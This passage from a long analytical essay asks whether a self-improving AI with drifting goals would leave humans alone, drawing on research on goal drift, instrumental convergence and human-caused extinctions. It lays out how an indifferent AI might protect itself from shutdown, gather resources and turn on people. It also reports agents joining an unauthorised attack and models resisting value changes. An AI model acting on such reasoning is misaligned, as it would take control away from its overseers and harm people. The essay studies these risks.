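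A successor might also learn from data its predecessor produced. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that such data can carry hidden traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told one model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

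Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to a model, and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on context. In one test, the share of the model's answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 19.9% with a different prompt and 12.9% with none. These results come from models whose parameters are public. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI models, where the same explanation may not apply because OpenAI does not disclose how it carries out this training.

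A favourite animal is a poor proxy for a final goal. But if goals could pass between models through training data in the same way, successors would become more like their predecessors, which is closer to goal preservation than to drift. Indifference to humans would spread this way only if an earlier system already had it.

### Coherence and repair

Some evidence suggests that more capable models have more definite goals to preserve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined how language models choose between states of the world. Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's traveller, became rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of the sampled cases in the largest. A single utility function also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. This weakens the objection that an AI's values would be too inconsistent for a utility function to describe. Arike and colleagues also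 mention earlier evidence that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to.

However, preferences can be coherent without being stable. The comparison covered models of different sizes and did not follow one model through a series of changes. Perfectly coherent preferences could also give no weight to human welfare.

Other work suggests that AI systems could repair some of the damage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems designed training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the systems had not used in designing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original target. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to work on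 the same faults.

If a self-improving AI could do this between upgrades, it might correct the kind of decline that Shao and colleagues observed. But public tests could already measure all ten faults, and this kind of repair moves a model towards whatever the tests reward. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research by AIs on how to align the next system could contain errors that neither people nor AIs notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident in the result. There may be no good test for goal drift, the fault that matters here. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), current testing has no general criterion for it, and telling drift apart from sensible adaptation is still an open problem.

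### The experiment nobody has run

No experiment has yet let a system redesign its own parameters and training over many generations without human correction. Stroganov's models went through many rounds but only edited text. The self-training models changed their parameters, but people designed the procedure and decided what it rewarded.

The existing results also don't establish the chance that any one upgrade replaces the system's final goal, which is the most important number in the calculation about twenty upgrades. The coding agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points after three rounds, but that measures a change in behavior, with the agent's parameters unchanged, and doesn't imply a 15% risk of goal loss per round. The 5% and 1% risks in the calculation remain assumptions.

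A proper test would have to compare each version with the original. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring drift this way, because small changes between successive versions can add up to a large one. Suppose a system's concern for human welfare fell by 1% with each redesign. Each version would look almost identical to the last, but after 100 redesigns only about 37% of the original concern (0.99^100) would remain.

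The test would also have to let the system do something other than work for people. In nearly all of these experiments, people supplied the tasks, so an agent that had stopped caring about humans would have had few ways to show it. The experiments showed no sign of growing indifference, but that is only weak evidence that a system free to choose its own projects would not become indifferent.

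## What a system with changed goals would want

If a self-improving AI lost its original goals, it would depart and leave humans alone, as the argument predicts, only if its new goals did not concern people at all. But the system could also come to care about humans, become hostile to them, or stop doing anything. An AI that cared about people might well stay to help them, and an inactive one would not leave Earth. Even an indifferent AI would have to be willing to give up the planet.

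### Moral insight and care for humans

On the most hopeful view, a mind that understands more will also better understand what is right. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists eight principles that a sentient superintelligence might follow. One is that a more conscious being could develop stronger compassion, fairness and care for weaker species. Van Belle rates his confidence in this principle as low. He notes that power corrupts some moral leaders and that an AI might become very powerful without becoming more conscious.

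Van Belle has more confidence in a principle that requires less compassion. A superintelligence might treat humans well because it hopes that its own, more capable successor will treat it well. But treating humans well would help the AI only if doing so influenced the successor, and an AI that could choose its successor's goals could protect itself more directly. Van Belle is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of less sentient beings. He calls all these confidence ratings subjective and says no empirical evidence supports the principles.

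The main reply to the hopeful view is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that might be unable to have complicated goals, or a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

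The thesis fits with the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone to act without some desire. On that view, an AI could learn every moral truth and still have no motivation to act on it. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, however, because even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an AI might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might become highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

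Moral realists, who think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants, can dispute this. Bostrom discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom answers that the man might still be an excellent planner, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

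A moral realist could reply that a superintelligence far exceeds humans in nearly every field, including moral reasoning, so it would be odd for it to miss moral facts that ordinary people grasp. The realist can also accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, because it is about which minds are possible, not which are likely. The thesis is therefore a good reason not to count on moral insight, but it doesn't show that such insight is improbable.

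Current AI systems know a lot about human morality. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But developers had trained the model to behave well, so its answer doesn't show whether moral knowledge would motivate a system without that training. The models that Shao and colleagues studied became less safe as they trained themselves on coding problems, which is some evidence against the idea that practice at difficult tasks brings greater care.

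### Hostility

*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) found that nearly all scientific and philosophical accounts of superintelligence reject the "robot uprising" of films. In these accounts, the danger is indifference, and the idea of spontaneous hostility projects human traits onto machines. A wish to harm humans, like a wish to help them, also has to be about humans. If goals changed at random, most of the new ones would presumably not mention people.

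Drift would start, though, from systems that people had trained on human writing to do human work, so the initial goals would not be random. A goal that already concerns people could change into a goal of harming them. Van Belle adds, with high confidence, that a diverse community of superintelligences might differ in their morality much more than humans do, in which case the best would be better, and the worst more malicious, than people can imagine.

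Hostility can be worth worrying about even if it isn't the typical outcome. If each of 1,000 AIs had an independent 0.1% chance of becoming hostile, the chance that at least one did would be about 63%, though one hostile AI among 999 others might not accomplish much.

### Inactivity

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that a superintelligence designed by people would eventually stop working. His example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The system scores 100 for putting the tiles in order, minus one for each step it takes. The puzzle takes two steps to solve, so the best possible score is 98. Menezes then lets the system rewrite its scoring rule. Since no score is higher than infinity, the system adopts a rule that awards infinity for any arrangement of the tiles and leaves the puzzle unsolved.

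Menezes thinks safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence could get around any barrier humans could design. He makes an exception for systems that evolve, since evolution keeps only those that persist. A designed system might also set off an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its own rule. Strong safeguards would allow more time for that to happen, so Menezes concludes that protecting the rule better makes the AI more dangerous.

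His conclusion depends on which rule the system uses to judge the rewrite. Under the original rule, rewriting the rule and then stopping scores −1 if the rewrite counts as a step, while solving the puzzle scores 98. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which judges by its current rule, would therefore solve the puzzle. Only their hedonistic agent would rewrite the rule to get an infinite score.

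An AI that has changed its goals to satisfy itself isn't necessarily harmless either. If its new rule gives every situation the same score, it has no reason to resist being switched off. But if it receives reward continuously for as long as it has power, it has a strong reason to guard its power supply. Developers would have little use for an inert AI and would probably replace it with one that kept working. Even if most self-improving systems became inert, the others could still come into conflict with people.

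### Why an indifferent system may still want resources

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They say humans associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them rise in rank. Female Asian elephants are also highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. In their view, AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they never had to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

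This is a good argument against survival or dominance as a final goal, and its premise that intelligence can serve any goal is close to Bostrom's own. But a system may seek to survive without an instinct for it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that a wide range of intelligent systems would probably pursue them. For an AI that is indifferent to humans, the reasoning goes like this:

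1. The AI has a final goal that depends on what happens in the future, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible.
2. It can do more for that goal if it still exists and still has the goal, so it has a reason to protect both.
3. Better technology would let it do more with what it has, and more energy and matter would let it build more computers.
4. People could switch it off, use the same materials, or build a rival AI, so it has a reason to reduce their ability to interfere.
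5. Harm to people counts for nothing in its goal, so it will accept any amount of harm that comes with these steps, unless the harm gets in the way of calculating pi.

None of this requires the AI to dislike anyone. Bostrom observes that humans might be threats to such a system and are certainly physical resources. The AI might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, then turn against them once it expected to calculate more without them.

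Recent events offer some evidence that AI agents pursue instrumental goals of this kind. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation set up an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the incident for METR, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because they thought it might be useful to the group in general. They were still pursuing a task people had set, so their behaviour is not evidence about goal drift.

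### Wanting power and pursuing it

Several philosophers object to this reasoning because they think an AI might not pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad adds that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue it to a catastrophic degree. He would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

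Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about states, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor, partly because they may care at least a little about people abroad. These are sound objections to the claim that every AI would seize control. They are much weaker when applied to an AI that is indifferent to humans, because in both examples concern for others is part of what restrains the agent. The departure argument assumes that the AI has lost that concern. It might still value other things that a takeover would damage, but people would be lucky if it did.

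Gallow also tests convergence mathematically by asking what a superintelligence with random desires would choose. He proves that it is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With three or more options, he finds some biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards not changing its desires, and towards choices that give it more choices later. By "bias" he means only that the AI is more likely to make the choice than if it picked at random. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. In reply to commenters, he noted that an AI might want not to exist, as some humans do, and that it could achieve some goals without existing.

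The weakness in Gallow's proof is that he makes the AI's desires random in a way that ordinary goals are not. He assumes that how much the AI likes one possible world gives no information about how much it likes any other. But an AI that wants to prove theorems will value a world with 1,001 proofs about as much as a world with 1,000, and anything that helps it prove theorems will be useful in both. Gallow accepts that training might make an AI's desires far from random, but sets that concern aside.

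Other mathematical arguments do support a bias towards power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a wide class of simplified environments, most randomly chosen goals are best served by keeping more options open. Suppose an AI can reach ten final situations. In one it is switched off, and the other nine require it to keep running. If it ranks the ten at random, its favourite will require it to keep running nine times out of ten.

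Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland contained 91 states and the outside world still contained nine, a random ranking would put a Dreamland state first 91% of the time. So either people could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what an AI will do. The second seems right, because a sensible AI would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But Bostrom's argument survives this objection, because it depends on what energy and matter can do, not on the number of states. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin identifies a different gap in Bostrom's argument, which needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

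Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of convergence. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or to make them more likely. If one option improves an agent's control in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it. But most real options improve control in some directions and reduce it in others, so the choice depends on the agent's goals.

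Tarsney's proof of this compares two kinds of power over ten equally likely outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome, and the other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An "easy to please" agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one will rule out the bad one, because that guarantees success, while boosting a good one gives it a 92% chance. A "hard to please" agent that likes only one outcome will boost it, because that gives it a 25% chance, while ruling out another gives it 11%. Nobody can say which option an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is.

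But Tarsney finds that convergence predicts behaviour much better when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost every goal benefits from being able to bring about nearly any outcome. A superintelligence that people could no longer resist might be in that position. Convergence would predict much less in a world of many evenly matched AIs. An AI that already expected to do very well without near-absolute power would also be less tempted by it, so one with good prospects in space might not bother to take control of Earth, depending on whether its goals can be satisfied.

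### Goals that can be satisfied

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with many goals will always want something more if even one of those goals is insatiable. They make this argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, part of the online material for their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some goals can be satisfied completely. A diver who runs short of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody at the surface stockpiles oxygen. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so a person with both wants will always want something more.

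The claim is easy to put into symbols. Let *S* be the value a system gets from all the goals it can fully satisfy, and let *r* be its stock of resources. Add one goal that always benefits from more resources, where *f*(*r*) is the value of *r* for that goal and *w* is the goal's weight:

total value = *S* + *w* × *f*(*r*)

Once the system has satisfied everything in *S*, more resources still raise the total through the last term, however small *w* is. The claim is therefore true if getting more resources takes no effort and damages nothing else the system values. Otherwise, the gain has to outweigh the effort and damage, and a goal with a tiny weight may not justify much effort.

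A system whose goals have steeply diminishing returns can still want more resources. Suppose the value of *r* units is 1 − 1/*r*. A system with 1,000 units has already achieved 99.9% of the maximum, and another unit would add only about a millionth. But if it uses its own resources to acquire more, the units it gives up matter just as little to it. If it can use one unit to gain two, it ends up with 1,001, one more than it started with. Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that cares less about the future. Such an agent gives little weight today to the benefit of launching a space probe in 100 million years, but it also gives little weight to the resources the launch would use.

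Diminishing returns matter much more when acquisition is risky. Suppose a system with 1,000 units could lose all but one of them by trying to take one more. If it valued every unit equally, it would accept a risk of up to one in 1,000. With the diminishing returns above, it would accept only up to one in a million. It would therefore be very reluctant to fight people over Earth while they could still do it serious damage. Once they couldn't, its caution would no longer protect them. Even a slight concern for human welfare, though, might then outweigh the millionth it stood to gain.

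Limiting an AI's goal to one place would not necessarily stop it from wanting resources elsewhere. Bostrom argues that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources across the cosmos, which it could use to build computers to work out the best use of the planet and defences to protect it. Similarly, an AI that cared only about a region of the asteroid belt could use material from Earth to defend that region, if the material was worth the effort of moving it there.

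Limiting a goal in time is more effective at discouraging an AI from acquiring resources. Gallow's example is an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would only delay the milk, and after the delivery it would have nothing left to do. This is an exception to the claim that AIs will keep acquiring resources. But such an AI has little reason to redesign itself many times, so it is unlikely to become the superintelligence in the argument.

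The exact wording of a limited goal also matters. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make 32 paperclips and then keeps checking that it has. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that has to paint a car red, which could keep checking the colour and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting the car blue. Suppose the first AI starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points of confidence and the second adds 0.09. The gain keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the AI keeps checking. If the goal also subtracted 0.1 points for every check, the AI would check once and stop.

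So people could design a goal that leaves an AI satisfied, but drift produces goals that nobody designed, and there may be many of them. If an AI had 50 goals, each with an independent 95% chance of being fully satisfiable, the chance that it could satisfy them all would be about 8%. Goals from the same training would probably resemble one another, which could make that chance considerably higher.

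## How humans have treated species with very different minds

No superintelligence exists, so the closest evidence of how a much more capable mind would treat weaker ones is how humans have treated other species. People can out-think every other animal, and most human goals have nothing to do with animals. If a large difference between minds prevented harm, the species least like humans should have been the safest.

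### What causes species to decline

People harm other species most by taking over land and by catching or cutting down what they want. In *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022) compared five causes of decline for a 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. They screened 45,162 studies and kept the 163 that compared at least two causes, so that a cause would not rank highly just because many researchers had studied it. They then treated each comparison like a match in a tournament and scored each cause from 0 to 4.

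Changes in land and sea use did the most damage, mainly because people expanded and intensified farming. Direct exploitation (fishing, logging, hunting and the wildlife trade) was a close second, and the difference was not statistically significant. Pollution came third, ahead of climate change and invasive species. The 2019 assessment ranked the same two causes highest but put climate change ahead of pollution. In the oceans, exploitation did the most damage and climate change came second.

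Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons contradicted the ranking, and far more of the evidence concerned vertebrates than plants or invertebrates. The ranking also can't show how often hostility matters, because the five causes did not include a wish to get rid of a species. But farmers usually clear forests to make fields, and trawler crews want fish. Pollution can do harm without a shared resource, since it can poison animals that nobody wants to catch and that eat nothing people eat. An AI's waste could harm people in the same way.

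### The loss of large mammals

Hunters with stone tools probably drove most of the world's largest land animals to extinction. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing more than a tonne that lived around 50,000 years ago, only 11 remain, according to the science magazine Cosmos. Australia lost 88% of its large mammal genera (groups of closely related species), South America 83%, North America 72% and Eurasia 35%, according to Our World in Data. Only about 5 million people were alive near the end of these extinctions.

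Researchers have long disagreed about whether humans or changes in climate caused the extinctions of large mammals. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) tested both explanations in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*. They mapped 177 large mammal species that disappeared worldwide or from a continent between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago, and calculated the share of large mammal species lost in each of 229 countries and regions. A region's history with humans and their extinct relatives predicted that share much better than changes in its climate did. Adding climate improved the prediction from human history only slightly.

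Losses were heaviest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, as in the Americas and Australia, and lightest in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside human hunters. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a later review, reports the same pattern. The minds of American mammoths presumably differed from human minds about as much as those of African elephants do, so cognitive distance can't explain why the elephants survived and the mammoths did not.

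Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, compared times instead of places. They estimated when each of 351 mammal species of all sizes disappeared over the past 126,000 years, then simulated the extinctions under different assumptions about their cause. Simulations based on human population density matched the record with 96% accuracy. Those based on global temperature were 64% accurate, hardly better than the 59% for a model with a constant extinction rate. Human numbers have mostly grown over this period, so other things that grew steadily might fit the record well too. The comparison between places is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on a shared trend over time.

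Andermann and colleagues estimate that mammal species now die out about 1,700 times as fast as they did 126,000 years ago. At the early rate, 351 extinctions would have taken 1.75 million years; at the present rate, they would take about 810. Humans did more harm as they became more capable and more numerous. A more capable AI need not be more dangerous, however, because greater ability can also make it easier to avoid another species or cooperate with it.

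Few if any of these hunters can have planned an extinction. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* estimates that the continent's large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. Even a much faster decline would have been hard to notice. If hunting shrank a population of 10,000 animals by 1% a year, fewer than 100 would be left after 460 years. Someone who hunted for 25 years would see the population shrink by about 22% and might blame bad luck. Long coexistence is therefore weak evidence that a more capable species is harmless.

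Many of the large species that survived also became rarer. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* compared 32 models of their population sizes and linked the declines to the spread of humans rather than to climate.

### Wild mammals, people and livestock by weight

Counts of extinct species leave out much of the harm, because a species can lose nearly all its members and still survive. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates the total weight of mammals instead. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, about as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the weight of wild mammals has more than halved. The weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70%, although only about 2% of their species have died out.

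According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans make up 36% of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%. The human figure is based on 7.95 billion people with an average weight of 50 kilograms. The wild mammal figures are much less certain. *The global biomass of wild mammals* estimates about 40 million tonnes for those in the sea, with a 95% confidence interval of 20 to 80 million. On land, researchers had worldwide population counts for only about 6% of species, though these make up most of the weight, and used a statistical model for the rest. Critics used another method to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) argues that the population sizes behind that figure are unreasonably high. Even 55 million tonnes would be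 about a twentieth of the combined weight of humans, livestock and pets.

Our World in Data also reports that the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that the estimate for 100,000 years ago is very uncertain.

Since the 1850s, people and their livestock have gained six to nine tonnes of biomass for every tonne that wild mammals have lost, so most of this growth did not come directly from replacing wild animals. According to Our World in Data, it relied on fossil fuels, synthetic fertilisers and better crops, which provided energy that wild animals had not been using. According to the departure argument, an AI would give up Earth once it found far more energy elsewhere. Humans found far more energy underground, but kept the land they were using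 and cleared more.

### Competition for the same resources

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same flask with the same food, and one of them died out. The survivor multiplied better on the available food, and neither species attacked the other. Bardi's *The Limits to AIs* uses this experiment to introduce the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two species can't coexist indefinitely if the same limited resource restricts them both. Gause later paired the losing species with another *Paramecium* that fed mainly in a different part of the tube, and both survived.

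Whether two populations can coexist depends on how much their niches overlap, but also on how large the populations are. Suppose Earth could support *K* people if there were no machines, and each machine uses up a fraction *a* of what one person needs. With *M* machines, the number of people Earth can support is:

people = *K* − *a* × *M*

In the standard equations for competition between species, the human population stops changing when it reaches the number of people that the resources left by the machines can support. Suppose Earth could support 10 billion people without machines, and there are 10 trillion machines. If each machine uses a ten-thousandth of the resources one person needs, Earth can still support 9 billion people. If each uses a thousandth, it can support nobody. How the machines think matters only if it changes how many there are or what they use. The calculation assumes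 that the machines take what they need first and don't limit themselves.

At least five human species, including ours, were alive 50,000 years ago. Bardi thinks the others disappeared because they needed the same things as our ancestors, without anyone setting out to exterminate them. Chimpanzees and bonobos survived, in his view, because people don't want to live in the trees of a hot, humid forest.

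But people do want the forest's timber, minerals and land. Loggers, miners and farmers have moved into the apes' habitat, hunters have killed apes for meat, and Ebola has killed many more. Surveys suggest that the number of western chimpanzees fell by about 80% between 1990 and 2014, and that of Grauer's gorillas, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, by about three-quarters in roughly 20 years. People and apes overlapped more as people found new uses for the forest. An AI might also find uses for things on Earth that it had previously ignored.

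### Ten cases compared

The following cases show how cognitive distance and niche overlap relate to what happened to each species. The ratings are rough judgements, and the cases were not chosen at random.

| Species | Cognitive distance | Niche overlap | Type of conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Very small | Very high | Unknown | Extinct |
| Chimpanzees | Small | Moderate and growing | One-sided harm, much of it a side effect | Steep decline |
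| Wolves | Medium | High, over livestock and game | One-sided harm, deliberate | Lost much of their range, now returning in places |
| Whales | Medium | Low | One-sided harm, for oil and meat | Steep decline, then partial recovery |
| Locusts | Large | High, over crops | Deliberate control | Most species survive, but one major species is extinct |
| Mosquitoes | Large | Low, though they feed on people | Deliberate control | Abundant |
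| Ants | Large | Low | Local one-sided harm | Abundant |
| Honeybees | Large | Low | Little, mostly mutual benefit | Abundant in human care |
| Gut bacteria | Extreme | Low | Little, mostly mutual benefit | Abundant |
| Deep-sea vent life | Extreme | Very low so far | Almost none so far | Mostly intact, though mining could change this |

Half of the ten cases ended badly, if locusts count as harmed because of the extinct species. Cognitive distance seems to predict harm well, and niche overlap predicts it just as well, so these cases can't show which matters more. All four species with minds closest to ours suffered badly, compared with only one of the other six. All four with moderate or high niche overlap also suffered badly, while among the six with low overlap, only whales did.

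Having a mind very different from ours may seem to protect a species from humans because of differences in size and breeding. Animals with minds like ours tend to be large and have few young, so even modest hunting can wipe them out. Insects and bacteria replace their losses quickly, which is partly why mosquitoes remain abundant after decades of poisoning. People are also large and breed slowly, so if an AI killed many of them, their numbers would recover more like those of chimpanzees than those of mosquitoes.

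Forests are a better test. Trees have no minds, so they are about as different from humans as a living thing can be, and hardly anyone is hostile to them. But they stand on land that farmers want, and people have cleared roughly a third of the world's forests since the last ice age.

The extinction of the Rocky Mountain locust also suggests that needing the same land can matter more than hostility. In the 1870s, swarms of the locusts devastated farms in the American West, and farmers fought them with fire and traps but could not get rid of them. The last recorded sighting of a live one was in 1902. The leading explanation is that settlers wiped out the species by accident when they ploughed and grazed the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

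Niche overlap doesn't predict what happened to whales, because people and whales mostly ate different food and whalers wanted the whales themselves. A better predictor of harm would also cover cases where the weaker species is itself the resource. Being used as a resource is probably a small part of the risk people face from an AI. All living people together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI would have little reason to attack them for their materials.

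### Evidence for the optimistic view

Organised two-sided conflict is most common between similar minds. Humans wage war on humans, groups of chimpanzees raid their neighbours, and ant colonies fight other ant colonies. Members of the same species usually want the same food and territory. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were eating farmers' wheat, but the emus ran away instead of fighting back. This record is fairly consistent with the prediction that a superintelligence would not wage war on people, but much less consistent with the prediction that it would not harm them.

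People also leave many species alone, including most plankton, deep-sea animals and microbes. If every species counts equally, humans have probably seriously harmed only a small minority. But the result depends on which species are counted. Of the 57 species of plant-eating mammals weighing more than a tonne, 46 have disappeared. Humanity's position seems closer to that of these mammals than to that of plankton, because people occupy much of the best land and use a lot of energy. People could also threaten an AI's plans, which would make them harder to ignore.

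Other species do well because they are useful. Honeybees pollinate crops and make honey, so people house them, treat their diseases and move them from farm to farm, although people could probably do them enormous damage. Such arrangements can also develop between a predator and its possible prey. Geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves hunt rodents there and usually leave the young monkeys alone. An AI might similarly benefit from human hands, senses or knowledge. It could also negotiate with people, which a beekeeper can't do with bees.

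Such an arrangement may end when the stronger party finds a cheaper substitute. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million by 1960 after farmers bought tractors and lorries, even though nobody had anything against horses. Being useful doesn't guarantee a good life either. People raise so many cattle for meat and milk that cattle make up 38% of the weight of all mammals, more than humans do.

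Some populations have recovered after people chose restraint. Most countries gave up commercial whaling in the 1980s, and the total weight of marine mammals has risen moderately in recent decades. Wolves have returned to parts of Europe and the United States under legal protection. Mountain gorillas, which rangers guard closely, increased from several hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 by 2018.

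Petroleum products replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, but this better alternative did not save the whales. Whalers killed far more of them in the twentieth century, when factories turned the oil into margarine and soap. Later recoveries depended on people caring about whales or obeying laws to protect them. An AI that had become indifferent to people would need some other reason not to harm them.

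Wild animals can also do well where people leave. Wolves and deer are common around the Chernobyl nuclear plant, where Soviet authorities evacuated the residents in 1986. But people often keep using land after they move away from it. More than half of the world's population lives in towns and cities, which cover a small share of the land, yet farming takes up nearly half of all habitable land. An AI could likewise move most of its activity to space and still use Earth.

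### Bardi's treeline

Bardi, who wrote his 2026 essay with the AI model Claude, accepts that AIs and humans will compete but expects them to end up living apart. He thinks AIs will run mainly on solar power, so their panels will compete with farms for land and people could be "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and no biological life could survive. Selection among the AIs could cause this even if none of them wanted it.

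Bardi suggests that something like a mountain's treeline might prevent this. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude trees can't grow and grass survives. Solar panels similarly work less well in cloudy regions and at high latitudes. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for humans. AIs would also find stronger and steadier sunlight in space, so they would put their limited resources there. Earth would become a minor source of energy for them, though they might keep some panels near the equator and mine metals that are rare in space.

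The AIs would separate from humans but keep some of their claims on Earth, and people would be much worse off. In the future Bardi describes, AIs have mined whatever minerals humans had not already used. People recycle the ruins of their old civilisation and possibly return to farming. Their population is smaller, and they never expand into space. Bardi expects the population to fall without violence, but AIs that took most of the remaining minerals and much of the land would still have done people serious one-sided harm.

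The treeline comparison also makes the barrier sound firmer than it is. Trees can't grow above the treeline, whereas Bardi accepts that AIs could cover the poorer land with panels and get less energy from them. They would hold back only while they had better uses for their materials. His division of the planet is also somewhat inconsistent. He lists wet tropical forests among the places that suit people better than panels, but later gives AIs the equatorial regions and leaves people the temperate and polar ones. In his account, competition for land also begins before AIs move to space, so people would have to get through that period first.

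Bardi also hopes for mutual benefit. AIs might find living cells a better source of some organic compounds than anything they could make in space, or they might use biological brains for computing because brains need little energy. Either would give them a reason to keep Earth's climate stable. But as with horses, that reason would last only until they found a more efficient alternative.

### From animals to AI

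Humans could not leave Earth when they displaced other species, and they need water, warmth and fertile land, as many other animals do. An AI might be able to operate where people can't live, and its needs might overlap with ours much less than a farmer's overlap with a chimpanzee's. If so, humans' treatment of other species makes conflict with AI seem more likely than it is.

Unlike mammoths, which did not design humans, people build AI systems, choose what to reward in training, and train them on human writing. The systems therefore start out knowing a great deal about human interests and perhaps having some concern for them, though this is reassuring only if the concern survives self-improvement. People can also talk to AI systems, make agreements with them and, for now, switch them off, whereas no other species has been able to bargain with humans.

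In other respects, the animal record may be too reassuring. People depend on other living things for food and pollination, so they have a selfish reason not to destroy them all. An AI that ran on electricity and could maintain its own machines might have no such reason. Many people also feel sympathy for whales and gorillas, but an indifferent AI would feel none for people. And humans took tens of thousands of years to spread around the world, while an AI could expand far faster, leaving people less time to adapt.

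The many extinctions humans have caused are not independent tests of how capable minds behave, because they all reflect the behavior of one species. They refute the idea that a large difference between minds guarantees safety, but we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI is to cause similar harm. That depends largely on whether the AI would want anything that people use.

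## What machines could use on Earth and in space

A growing AI would need energy, metals, a way to get rid of heat, and factories to make more machines. Space has far more energy than Earth, but Earth has all the factories and about half of the rocky material in the inner solar system. Svedic compares the habitats where humans and computers do best, but an AI would also need a place to build its computers. Whether Earth or space was better for that would depend on how much it had already built.

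### Earth's share of sunlight

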